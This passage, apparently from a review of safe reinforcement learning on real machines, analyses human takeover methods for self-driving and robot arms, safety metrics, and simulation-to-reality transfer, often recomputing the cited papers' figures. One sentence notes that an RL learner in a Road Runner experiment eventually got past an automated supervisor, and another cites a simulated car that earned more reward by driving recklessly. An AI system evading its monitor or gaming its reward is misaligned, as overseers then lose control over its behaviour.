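$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose next. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the driver takes over as the car drifts towards a kerb. The overridden action has a value of −1. As long as the policy would still choose that action, the step before it gets −0.9 and the one before that −0.81, which discourages the policy from approaching the kerb. Once the policy has learned to steer back as the driver did, those earlier steps get +0.9 and +0.81, because the approach no longer leads to a mistake. Without propagation, PVP's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

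In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PVP into an algorithm called H-DSAC and trained it on a real vehicle. H-DSAC predicts a distribution of values, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. The labels are still +1 and −1, but a label moves the mean less when the predicted spread is wide. H-DSAC also favours varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring between takeovers.

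### Collisions in simulation

Before the real-world experiment, Li and colleagues compared H-DSAC with other methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and randomly placed obstacles. A person watched the learner on a screen and could take over with a racing wheel. The other methods included SAC and DSAC, standard algorithms that reuse past experience. Each collision counted as one safety violation. The policies were trained on 20 scenarios and tested on ten new ones at the end. The success rate was the share of test episodes in which the car reached its destination.

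| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 45,120 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 0.77 |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Person driving alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

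Producing one trained policy took about 1,400 times as many collisions with PPO as with H-DSAC, and about 250 times as many with SAC. But H-DSAC trained for only a twentieth as many steps, so PPO's collision rate per step was 70 times H-DSAC's, and SAC's was 12 times. The rate indicates how dangerous it is to spend an hour near the learner. Even these smaller ratios may understate the benefit of takeovers, since PPO and SAC had many more steps in which to improve.

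H-DSAC's collision rate is low partly because a person drove 30% of the time. If this person crashed as rarely during takeovers as when driving alone, they would account for about seven of the 32 collisions. The other 25 would have happened during the learner's 35,200 steps, a rate of about 0.7 per 1,000 steps.

The person's own 23 collisions suggest a limit on what supervision can achieve here. In Peng and colleagues' experiments in the same simulator, 37,000 steps took about an hour. At that pace, H-DSAC's training lasted about 80 minutes and included a collision every two and a half minutes. MetaDrive's roads are deliberately full of obstacles, but that rate would be unacceptable on a real street. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) added automatic shields to the human override and still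 recorded 29 safety violations during training in MetaDrive.

Peng and colleagues' results are less favourable to takeovers. PVP had 77 collisions in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 per 1,000. TD3, a standard algorithm with no human help, had 1.7 per 1,000 over a million steps, and SAC had 2.8. PVP avoided collisions mainly by learning in far fewer steps, and its final policy had a higher success rate than TD3's (0.86 against 0.70). The supervisors used a keyboard instead of a wheel, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. But the tasks or settings must have differed too, because SAC has no supervisor and its collision rate was also nearly three times as high in Li and colleagues' study as in this one. Both studies support a large reduction in total collisions, but the reduction per step is much less certain.

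H-DSAC's lead over PVP is also too small to mean much, because Li and colleagues ran each method only three times. Its advantage over plain demonstrations is clearer. A policy that only imitated 50,000 recorded steps of human driving never reached its destination in the tests, and H-DSAC needed less than a third as much human driving.

### Training on campus roads

Li and colleagues then trained H-DSAC from scratch on an unmanned ground vehicle, on campus roads at Tianjin University with real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Other software detected obstacles and gave the policy 240 distance measurements, the vehicle's position in its lane and the next 30 checkpoints on the route, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images.

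Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. For the first 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over often. By step 40,000 it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers rose again at around step 50,000, when Li and colleagues introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. They had fallen again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route unaided. In later tests it yielded to a crossing pedestrian, and on a route it had not trained on, it drove around a stationary vehicle and through a busy junction.

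The paper gives the training time as about two hours, but 100,000 steps at ten per second take nearly 2.8 hours. Two hours allows only 72,000 steps, fewer than the vehicle needed before it could drive the route by itself.

Li and colleagues conclude that H-DSAC learned with low safety costs, but all their collision counts come from the simulator. They do not report how many collisions or near misses the real vehicle had, or how fast it drove. The takeover rate is a poor substitute for these counts, because it falls both when the policy improves and when the driver becomes less attentive. The last 20,000 steps also cover only 33 minutes of driving. Even if the driver never intervened in that time, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a policy that needs a takeover every 11 minutes on average.

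The experiment does show that a policy can learn to drive a simple route on a real vehicle in an afternoon. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) took no more than 15 minutes to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch to avoid collisions or follow a person. Researchers also use human corrections to train robot arms.

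### How reliable the supervisor has to be

Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how often the vehicle does something the supervisor would not want. Let $\kappa$ be the probability per step that the learner chooses an undesired action and the person fails to stop it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the person's own action is undesired, and $\psi$ the share of steps that the person drives. Then the average number of undesired actions per step is at most

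$$\kappa + \varepsilon\psi.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the supervisor misses an undesired action once in 10,000 steps, makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 of their own actions, and drives 30% of the time. The limit is then 0.0004 per step, or 40 undesired actions in a run as long as the one in Tianjin. For the limit for the run to fall below one, the two kinds of error together would have to occur less than once in 100,000 steps. The formula also assumes that people are as reliable during takeovers as on average, although they take over in the most difficult moments. Without that assumption, the limit is $\kappa + \varepsilon$ per step, or 110 undesired actions in this example.

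Reaction time matters more as speed increases. Suppose a supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to react, the time a person took to judge one observation in the Pong experiment, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 km/h, it stops within 2.9 metres. At 50 km/h, it travels 11 metres before the brakes go on and 27 metres in total. A real driver may need longer, because they also have to judge whether the learner is about to brake. Saunders and colleagues accept that their method rules out inherently fast tasks. They also used only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and they note that some car accidents can't be prevented that late.

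Exploration makes the supervisor's job harder, since a driver cannot easily anticipate random movements. Kendall and colleagues describe a trade-off between the usefulness of exploration noise and the comfort of the safety driver. PVP's policy adds no randomness to its actions, because the supervisors had found noisy agents exhausting to monitor and correct. When Peng and colleagues tried a randomized policy in CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 20%. The supervisors said they struggled to respond when the car suddenly headed for the roadside.

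### Learning from late corrections

Takeovers that come too late are also poor examples to copy. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers from human-supervised vehicles in three Chinese cities. A policy that imitates a late takeover may learn to wait until the last moment, as the driver did. Some drivers intervened when the car's plan was reasonable, and imitating them could discourage good driving.

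Ren and colleagues generated alternatives for the six seconds before each takeover. Some started the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others varied the car's own plans. A second network scored the alternatives, and the best one replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time.

In tests on 587 traffic scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the original policy succeeded in 70.9%, a policy that imitated the drivers directly in 75.3%, and one retrained with the new method in 81.6%. In scenes where another car cut in, direct imitation succeeded in 84.9%, slightly below the original policy's 86.9%, while the new method reached 92.7%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to the policy's car, so the results may not carry over fully to real traffic.

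This approach also avoids exploration on the road, because the vehicles drive with a fixed policy and all retraining happens offline. The disadvantage is that the recordings include only situations that the existing policy gets into.

### Fatigue and labour

Peng and colleagues limited each session to one hour and required at least three hours of rest between sessions. Under those rules, one person would need almost nine hours to supervise the 2.8 hours of training in Tianjin. Their participants also sat safely in front of a screen. On a road, the supervisor has to stay as alert after half an hour without a takeover as at the beginning, when the learner constantly makes mistakes.

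Every learning vehicle also needs its own attentive person. Fast learning makes this practical for a simple route, whereas the million steps that PPO and SAC used would take ten times as long as the run in Tianjin. But rare dangers take much longer to appear, as the 110-day estimate for Pong illustrates. *UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to save labour by training a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person only as a backup. Relying on such an agent alone is risky. In the Road Runner experiment, the learner eventually got past an automated supervisor that had worked for millions of frames.

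### People who did not agree to take part

Training on shared roads exposes pedestrians to risks they haven't agreed to, whereas a safety driver knows the risks and can refuse the job. Peng and colleagues had ethics board approval and written consent from five paid participants, even though their experiments took place entirely in simulation. Li, Peng and Zhou chose a simulator because of the potential risks to human subjects. In the campus experiment, Li and colleagues put an untrained policy on roads that other people were using. They do not mention an ethics review, warning signs or consent, though they may have taken these precautions without describing them. They waited until about halfway through training to introduce the harder encounters, which gave the policy time to learn basic control first.

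Researchers can avoid most of this risk by recording takeovers where there are no bystanders. *CoReVLA* (2025) collects them from drivers in an immersive simulator and uses them to refine the policy. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also starts in simulation, then transfers the policy to a real vehicle. The policy can therefore already drive when it first encounters real pedestrians, but its supervisor still has to react in time if it misjudges them.

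## Reinforcement learning on real robots

Most reinforcement learning on real hardware takes place in laboratories, with robot arms and walking robots. A robot arm learning on a bench can mostly damage only itself and the objects around it, so researchers can let it fail more often than they could let a car fail.

Researchers count falls, collisions, broken or lost objects, takeovers and manual resets, and one count can rise without the others. If a robot arm drops an earbud on the floor, that counts as one lost object and one reset, but no takeover. If the arm is controlled 30 times a second and an operator takes over for ten seconds to align the gripper with a socket, the log will contain 300 takeover steps, although nothing was in danger.

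### Why most robots start from demonstrations

Robots can learn some skills from scratch on real hardware. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a four-legged robot learned to walk in two hours without training in simulation. Walking suits this approach because even a clumsy step forward can earn some reward. Many robot arm tasks, however, give a reward only at the end. A robot learning to plug in a phone charger may receive a reward of 1 when the charger is in and 0 at every other step, and random movements will almost never plug it in.

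*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that train a policy from scratch, with 90 episodes to learn to hang a snack packet on a rack. Both finished with a 0% success rate, and the operator had to control the robot for more than 90% of the training steps. In *UniIntervene++*, a robot that learned without assistance also finished with a 0% success rate on both tasks where the researchers tried it.

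Current work therefore usually starts from a policy trained on demonstrations. Often this is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers adapt it to the task with more demonstrations (200 to 900 per task in Zhao and colleagues' experiments) and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, point out that a long task succeeds only if every part does, so its success rate is roughly the product of the rates for the parts. If four parts of a task each succeed 99% of the time and a fifth succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds 48% of the time. Raising the fifth part to 95% brings the whole task to 91%, whereas perfecting the other four brings it only to 50%. Su and colleagues therefore let the robot practise only the weak parts. One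 of their robots had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. After practising the plugging-in step for 29 minutes, it completed the task in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 10.

Fine-tuning also makes early training much less erratic. Su and colleagues freeze the original policy and train a small second network that adds a limited correction to its actions. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially follows the original policy, apart from exploration noise. The vehicle in Tianjin, which learned from scratch, moved almost at random at first.

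Freezing the original policy also protects its existing skills. Su and colleagues tested another method, which retrains the whole model, but without the human corrections that method normally uses. Success on the cable task fell from 10 of 20 attempts to 4 of 20, and the retrained model sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which the original policy did reliably.

### How Failure-Aware RL works

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures that a robot cannot put right by itself, such as breaking a glass or pushing an object out of reach. The method needs demonstrations of success, recovery from near-failures, and failure before the robot starts to practise. Li and colleagues use them to train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next and whether that will break a constraint.

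Before each action, the world model simulates the next $H$ steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted risk:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\Pr(\text{violation at step } i)$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. If $C_H$ is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. For example, suppose the predicted risks for the next four steps are 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted total is about 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.3 the recovery policy takes over, even though the first step has no predicted risk.

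Only the task policy continues to learn during practice. Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because they have too little failure data to train it further. When the recovery policy replaces an action, the replacement goes into the training data, so the task policy can learn from it.

Failure-Aware RL checks whether the task policy is about to fail, but not whether the recovery policy can still prevent the failure. This test is weaker than SOOPER's, which checks that the fallback policy could still finish within the budget. For example, a warning a few steps ahead is too late if a ball is already rolling too fast for the arm to catch.

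Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument that replacing risky actions improves learning as well as safety. Roughly, the benefit is at least

$$p_{\text{risk}} \cdot \delta \cdot (1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}),$$

minus a term that grows with $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$. Here $p_{\text{risk}}$ is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, $\delta$ is how much more reward safe actions earn than risky ones, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is how often the recovery policy fails to act safely. The argument assumes that $\delta$ is positive. This is reasonable if a failure also ruins the task, as when the robot knocks the ball off the pitch. It is false for the self-driving car in OpenAI's example, which earned more by driving recklessly.

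### Results on a real arm

Li and colleagues tested Failure-Aware RL on a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. In three separate tasks, the arm pushed an object that they treated as fragile around a wall, pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and knocked a ball towards a target on uneven turf. For each task, they compared 50 training episodes using Failure-Aware RL with 50 using Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without protection. They report that Failure-Aware RL reduced failures requiring intervention by 73.1% and improved performance by 11.3% on average.

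The chart behind the first figure counts failing steps, not failed episodes. The robot made about five decisions a second, so an object that stayed against the wall for four seconds could count as 20 failures. The reduction could come from fewer incidents, shorter ones or both, so the number of times a person had to step in may not have fallen by 73.1%.

The second figure is easy to misread as an advantage over Uni-O4. The table shows the average return before and after fine-tuning.

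| Task | Uni-O4, before | Uni-O4, after | Failure-Aware RL, before | Failure-Aware RL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Ball | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The 11.3% matches the average improvement of Failure-Aware RL over its own starting point. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%. Failure-Aware RL finished about 9% higher than Uni-O4 on average, but it had also started higher, and most of the difference came from the task with the moving obstacle. Returns varied widely between episodes. The results suggest that protection did not hold learning back much, but they don't show that it made the robot learn faster.

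### Thousands of failures in simulation

Li and colleagues also built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which an arm can push an object out of bounds or into a wall, or hit a vase. Over a million training steps, Failure-Aware RL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4 on average, but it still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per task. At the real arm's pace of five decisions a second, a million steps would take about 56 hours, with a failure every four minutes on the best task and every minute on the worst.

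They also replaced the world model with a simpler safety critic, which does not predict the steps in between. Failures rose on all four tasks, by 92% in the ball task. The 14% increase in the vase task could be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs. Overall, the results support simulating several steps ahead when objects keep moving by themselves.

Three standard constrained methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, earned far less reward than Failure-Aware RL when they fine-tuned the same starting policy. On one task, their returns were at most 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. Li and colleagues report only reward for this comparison, so it does not show whether the constrained methods had fewer failures.

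### Whether deliberate failures count

The world model can predict failures only because it was trained on data from them. In simulation, Li and colleagues added noise to the starting policy and recorded 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from runs that failed. On the real arm, people steered the robot by remote control into failures that it would probably have had by itself. The 73.1% figure covers only the training after these failures were collected.

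Li and colleagues collected 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. If this is the total for all three kinds of demonstration, and a third were failures, people staged about 13 to 27 failures per task. If it is the number for each kind, they staged 40 to 80. A training run of 50 episodes can contain at most 50 failures, so the staged failures may have offset much or all of the reduction in failures during training.

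A published record should list staged failures separately from failures during practice, because readers use the record for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to stand next to a learning robot needs the failure rate during practice, which staged failures do not affect. Someone comparing everything required to produce a trained policy should include staged failures, because Failure-Aware RL needs them and Uni-O4 does not.

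One advantage of staging failures is that a person can choose the moment, move slowly and use a cheap object in place of a fragile one. Li and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 minutes for each kind of demonstration. But this works only for failures that somebody can stage safely. A dummy might provide some of the data for an arm striking a person.

### Learning from an operator's corrections

Other methods rely on a human operator to take over, as the driving experiments did. HIL-SERL, a widely used system of this kind, adds the operator's corrections to the robot's training data. Researchers usually report the intervention rate, the share of training steps during which a person controls the robot.

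Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that people correct some movements more consistently than others. When operators corrected the arm that was plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. BEE predicts the corrected action $\hat a_j$ for each joint $j$ and how much such corrections vary, $\sigma_j$. It then keeps the policy's action $a_j$ close to the prediction:

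$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of action values. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 1 to the sum if $\sigma_j$ is 0.1, but only 0.11 if $\sigma_j$ is 0.3. The policy therefore stays close to the operator where the operator is consistent, and searches for something better elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues call this a constraint and track how often the policy violates it, but a violation here means only that the robot departs from what a person would have done.

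BEE raised the success rate from 90% to 100% at plugging in the charger, from 0% to 85% at hanging the snack packet, and from 37% to 90% at aligning a cloth. The operator controlled the robot for 12%, 17% and 65% of the steps respectively. All 60 test attempts with the charger succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level.

Operators can also give poor corrections. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which an operator controls by moving their own body. After a takeover, even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adjusted to the robot's posture. A policy that imitated every correction performed worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations. *ROVE* instead estimates which actions led to progress and favours those. Over three rounds of practice and retraining, the success rate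 rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard (20 test attempts) and from 57% to 87% for putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts).

A robot can also benefit from an operator's correction without further practice. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model infers a general rule, such as keeping a mug upright while placing it, from the correction and the operator's explanation. The robot's original policy then proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one that best follows the rule. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots completed 61.0% of the task on average, against 35.1% with the next-best method. The robot does not explore, so the only new risks come from using the policy and collecting the corrections.

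### Automating the decision to intervene

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a second network to take over most interventions from the operator. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, as a value $V_t$ from 0 to 1, and compares its recent progress with an expected rate $\epsilon$ per step:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

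Suppose the expected rate of progress is 0.05 per step and the robot has made no progress for five steps. Ignoring the discount $\gamma_r$, $R_t$ is 0.2 if the robot is a fifth of the way through the task and 0.025 if it is nine tenths of the way through. When $R_t$ is high enough, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier correction.

This trigger responds to lack of progress rather than danger. Repeatedly fumbling a soft towel will set it off, but breaking something while moving quickly towards the goal may not. Deng and colleagues argue that most of the human effort in this kind of training goes into dealing with unproductive practice, not catastrophic failure. If they are right, a lower intervention rate mainly reflects saved labour.

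The table compares the methods on real robots. Each group of rows comes from a different set of experiments. RLT is another method that fine-tunes a frozen vision-language-action model, and AutoSERL automates corrections using a single demonstration.

| Experiments and method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| *BEE* (three tasks): RLT | 51% | 57% |
| *BEE* (three tasks): BEE | 92% | 32% |
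| *UniIntervene* (five tasks): HIL-SERL | 81% | 34% |
| *UniIntervene* (five tasks): with Failure-Aware RL | 77% | 25% |
| *UniIntervene* (five tasks): with UniIntervene | 88% | 15% |
| *UniIntervene++* (five tasks): HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| *UniIntervene++* (five tasks): AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| *UniIntervene++* (five tasks): UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| *UniIntervene++* (five tasks): UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

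In Deng and colleagues' tests, Failure-Aware RL reduced human control by more than a quarter but succeeded slightly less often than HIL-SERL alone. They attribute the lower success rate to failures that are hard to see, such as a memory module that looks seated but isn't. UniIntervene's seven-point lead over HIL-SERL could be chance, since each method was tested only 100 times. Its reduction in human control is much larger and appeared on all five tasks.

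Intervention rates from different papers are not comparable. *UniIntervene* and *UniIntervene++* both used HIL-SERL to train the same model of arm to wipe a whiteboard, and the final success rate was 85% in each. The operator controlled the robot for 30.5% of the steps in *UniIntervene* and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*. The operator's habits and details of the set-up can therefore affect the rate as much as the choice of method.

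UniIntervene++ reduced human control to 0.77%, but the robot still received help for 56% of its training steps. Most of the help came from two automatic controllers, one that guided the arm back to a demonstrated path and one that followed a task-specific program. When the researchers removed the program on two tasks, success fell to zero on both. The longest run, in which the robot moved a ring, lasted 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of it. As the policy improved at this task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

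The few remaining takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the policy could reach unsafe states. These brief takeovers may therefore matter more for safety than the hours of routine correction that the method automated. The papers' main results don't include counts of unsafe states, collisions or damaged parts. The race car and the air hockey arm had explicit constraints, so their experimenters could report how far the robots exceeded them. Without similar measurements for the arms in these papers, nobody can tell whether a robot with few takeovers was safer or had an operator who waited longer before intervening.

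### Falls by walking robots

Falls are easier to count, because a walking robot has either fallen or it hasn't. A fall can break the robot, and someone may have to set it upright. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) combined a safety constraint with a schedule of walking directions that kept the robot inside its training area. Its method needed less than a tenth as many manual resets as an earlier system that also learned on hardware. The robot's simple shape made it easy to write a controller that stood it up again, so a person did not always have to help after a fall.

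*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports how often a four-legged robot fell while learning on hardware with a second, safe policy to protect it. The robot did not fall in 45 minutes of learning to walk with less energy or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. In that time, it learned to use 34% less energy than with its standard trot and, on two legs, to make up to four jumps instead of two.

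No falls in 74 minutes is a good result, but the record is short. If the fall rate was the same in both walking tasks, the result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one fall every 25 minutes. Four falls in 28 minutes would be an average of one every seven minutes. That rate may be acceptable for a small robot on a soft floor, but not for a heavy one near people.

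A fall count must also account for what the robot learned, because a robot can avoid falling by not moving. *SafeExplorer*, which ran its experiments in simulation, counts the falls before the robot's average reward passes a chosen threshold and stays above it. This measure favours methods that learn quickly as well as those that cause few falls. The average fall count includes only the runs that reached the threshold, so it must be reported with the number of those runs. Otherwise, a method that fails in most runs could look safe because of a few lucky ones.

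### Grading damage by severity

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage tracking to household simulators to record how severe an error is. The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose health from impacts, pressure, extreme heat or cold, and spills. An object's health is that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, the software splits the contact forces on a part into those along the direction in which it is accelerating, $F_{\parallel}$, and those across it, $F_{\perp}$. The first kind is typical of impacts and the second of squeezing. The damage at each step is

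$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the part can bear without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage accumulates beyond that load. If both weights are 1, $\Lambda = 2$, and a glass can bear 20 newtons, then a load of 15 newtons does no damage, 30 newtons removes 20 points of health, and 70 newtons destroys the glass in one step.

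Balaji and colleagues used this measure to test GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, and found damage that success rates alone would not show. The model opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but opened it without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 8%.

The damage score can also serve as a penalty during reinforcement learning. After learning from scratch to place a plate, a simulated robot completed the task safely more than 80% of the time when trained with the penalty, and almost never when trained without it. Fine-tuning an existing policy with the penalty raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf.

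Balaji and colleagues also transferred two policies for each of two tasks to a real Franka arm. One policy had learned from all the demonstrations recorded without damage feedback, and the other only from episodes with little simulated damage. Unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, fell from 15 of 20 attempts to 3, a difference too large to be chance, while the task completion rate stayed about the same. However, these policies had learned by imitation and did not explore on the real arm, so the result is stronger evidence for the damage measure than for reinforcement learning on hardware.

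People set the scale's thresholds for each object by hand, and Balaji and colleagues describe the formulas as approximations of the real physics. A broken egg and a broken laptop both have a health of zero, so a designer who cares about the difference must add weights. The scale covers objects and the robot, but not injuries to people.

### Precautions around the robot

Physical limits can make an error harmless even when the software fails to prevent it. The simplest limit restricts what the learner can change. When Su and colleagues trained a robot to pick up toy bricks, the learned correction could change only how far the gripper opened, and only within set bounds. The frozen policy controlled every other movement, so a bad correction could make the robot drop a brick but not swing its arm. The robot could also move for only a limited time in each attempt.

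Speed limits work because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed. An arm moving at 0.25 metres a second hits with a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 metre a second. Force limits protect parts that stay in contact, although the limit on the robot neck's tendons did not prevent wear.

Compliant control makes the arm yield when it meets resistance. The controller behaves like a spring between the position the policy commands and the position the arm has reached. If the commanded position is 2 centimetres below a table's surface, a stiff spring of 2,000 newtons per metre presses with 40 newtons, while a soft one of 200 newtons per metre presses with 4. But the soft spring is less precise, which matters when inserting a plug. The hardware can provide some of this compliance instead. Two of Su and colleagues' tasks used grippers with flexible fingertips that mould to an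 object.

Handing control to a person also needs care. In *ROVE*, when the supervisor saw a likely failure, the policy paused while the operator matched the robot's posture. A filter then smoothed the first commands, because even a small mismatch could have made the joints jerk. In the UniIntervene++ experiments, the arm had limits on its actions, and a person could override both the policy and the automatic controllers at any time.

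The papers on robot arms give little information about fences, padding or emergency stops, although laboratories may use them routinely. A fence keeps people out of reach, padding softens falls and collisions, and an emergency stop halts the robot whatever the policy is doing. Without a description of these measures, another laboratory cannot tell how far the learning method, rather than the measures, prevented accidents. A team that copies only the software may have more accidents than the original team.

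## Training in simulation and transferring to real machines

A robotics laboratory needs fences, force limits and attentive operators because its robots make mistakes on real hardware. If a robot trained in a simulator instead, and engineers copied only the finished policy to the machine, violations during training might not matter. Several developers of self-driving vehicles take this approach. Its weakness is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real machine and its surroundings behave.

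### The case for crashing in a simulator

In a simulator, a robot or car can learn from crashes without causing harm. The robot beside the frozen pond could fall through simulated ice as often as it needed to. Someone would still have to specify how thick the real ice is, so a simulator is one way of giving the learner prior knowledge. Simulators can also repeat events that nobody would stage on a road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

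*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. The policy learned by self-play, which means that it controlled all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in the simulated town. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of nonstop driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

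After 100 million steps of practice (counting each vehicle's steps separately), the policy's cars still left their lanes and crashed. In a test where an obstruction squeezed several lanes into one, all the cars got through reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km of driving. Training took a trillion steps in total, ten million times as many as H-DSAC took on campus roads.

The simulation deliberately included dangerous drivers, which nobody could do on a real road. Each driver's reward had its own random weights for collisions, red lights and other terms, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No driver could see the others' weights, so the policy had to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver.

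Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes based on real recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged only five to be both the policy's fault and avoidable. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

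In a longer test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the policy because in that test it also controlled all the other road users, which were set to prioritize safety, and the simulator added less noise than during training. The policy also read the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they did all their work in simulation and that nobody can make claims about the physical world before transferring such a policy to it.

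### Training across many versions of a simulator

Engineers never know a real car's exact grip, weight or steering response, so they train the policy on many versions of the simulator. This is called domain randomisation. If $\xi$ stands for the uncertain settings and $p$ for the range of values that the designer considers plausible, the aim of training is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

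A policy that does well across the whole range of simulated settings should also do well on the real machine, if the real settings fall within that range. But the policy's score is also an average, so it can be high even if the policy fails in settings that come up rarely.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, with the eventual aim of putting a policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. In their early runs, the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. The researchers therefore gave each car a grip coefficient $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3 and limited its acceleration to $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². On a bend with radius $r$, the highest possible speed is then

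$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}.$$

For a radius of 20 metres, this gives 42 km/h with the worst grip in the range and 57 km/h with the best. Because the policy cannot observe $\mu$ and a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide, training favours leaving some margin. However, the range does not cover bad weather. The car on the wet road in the earlier braking example, which can brake at only 4 m/s², has a $\mu$ of about 0.41.

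The simulated cars also steered and accelerated up to 10% more or less than the policy commanded. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which has more complicated vehicle dynamics. Testing a policy in a second simulator is an easy way to find such failures before moving it to a real car. Even with the variation, the policies scored at most 30 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, compared with at least 92 for Gigaflow's policy, but they had also trained on much less driving, between 57 and 630 simulated years.

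### Rebuilding real scenes

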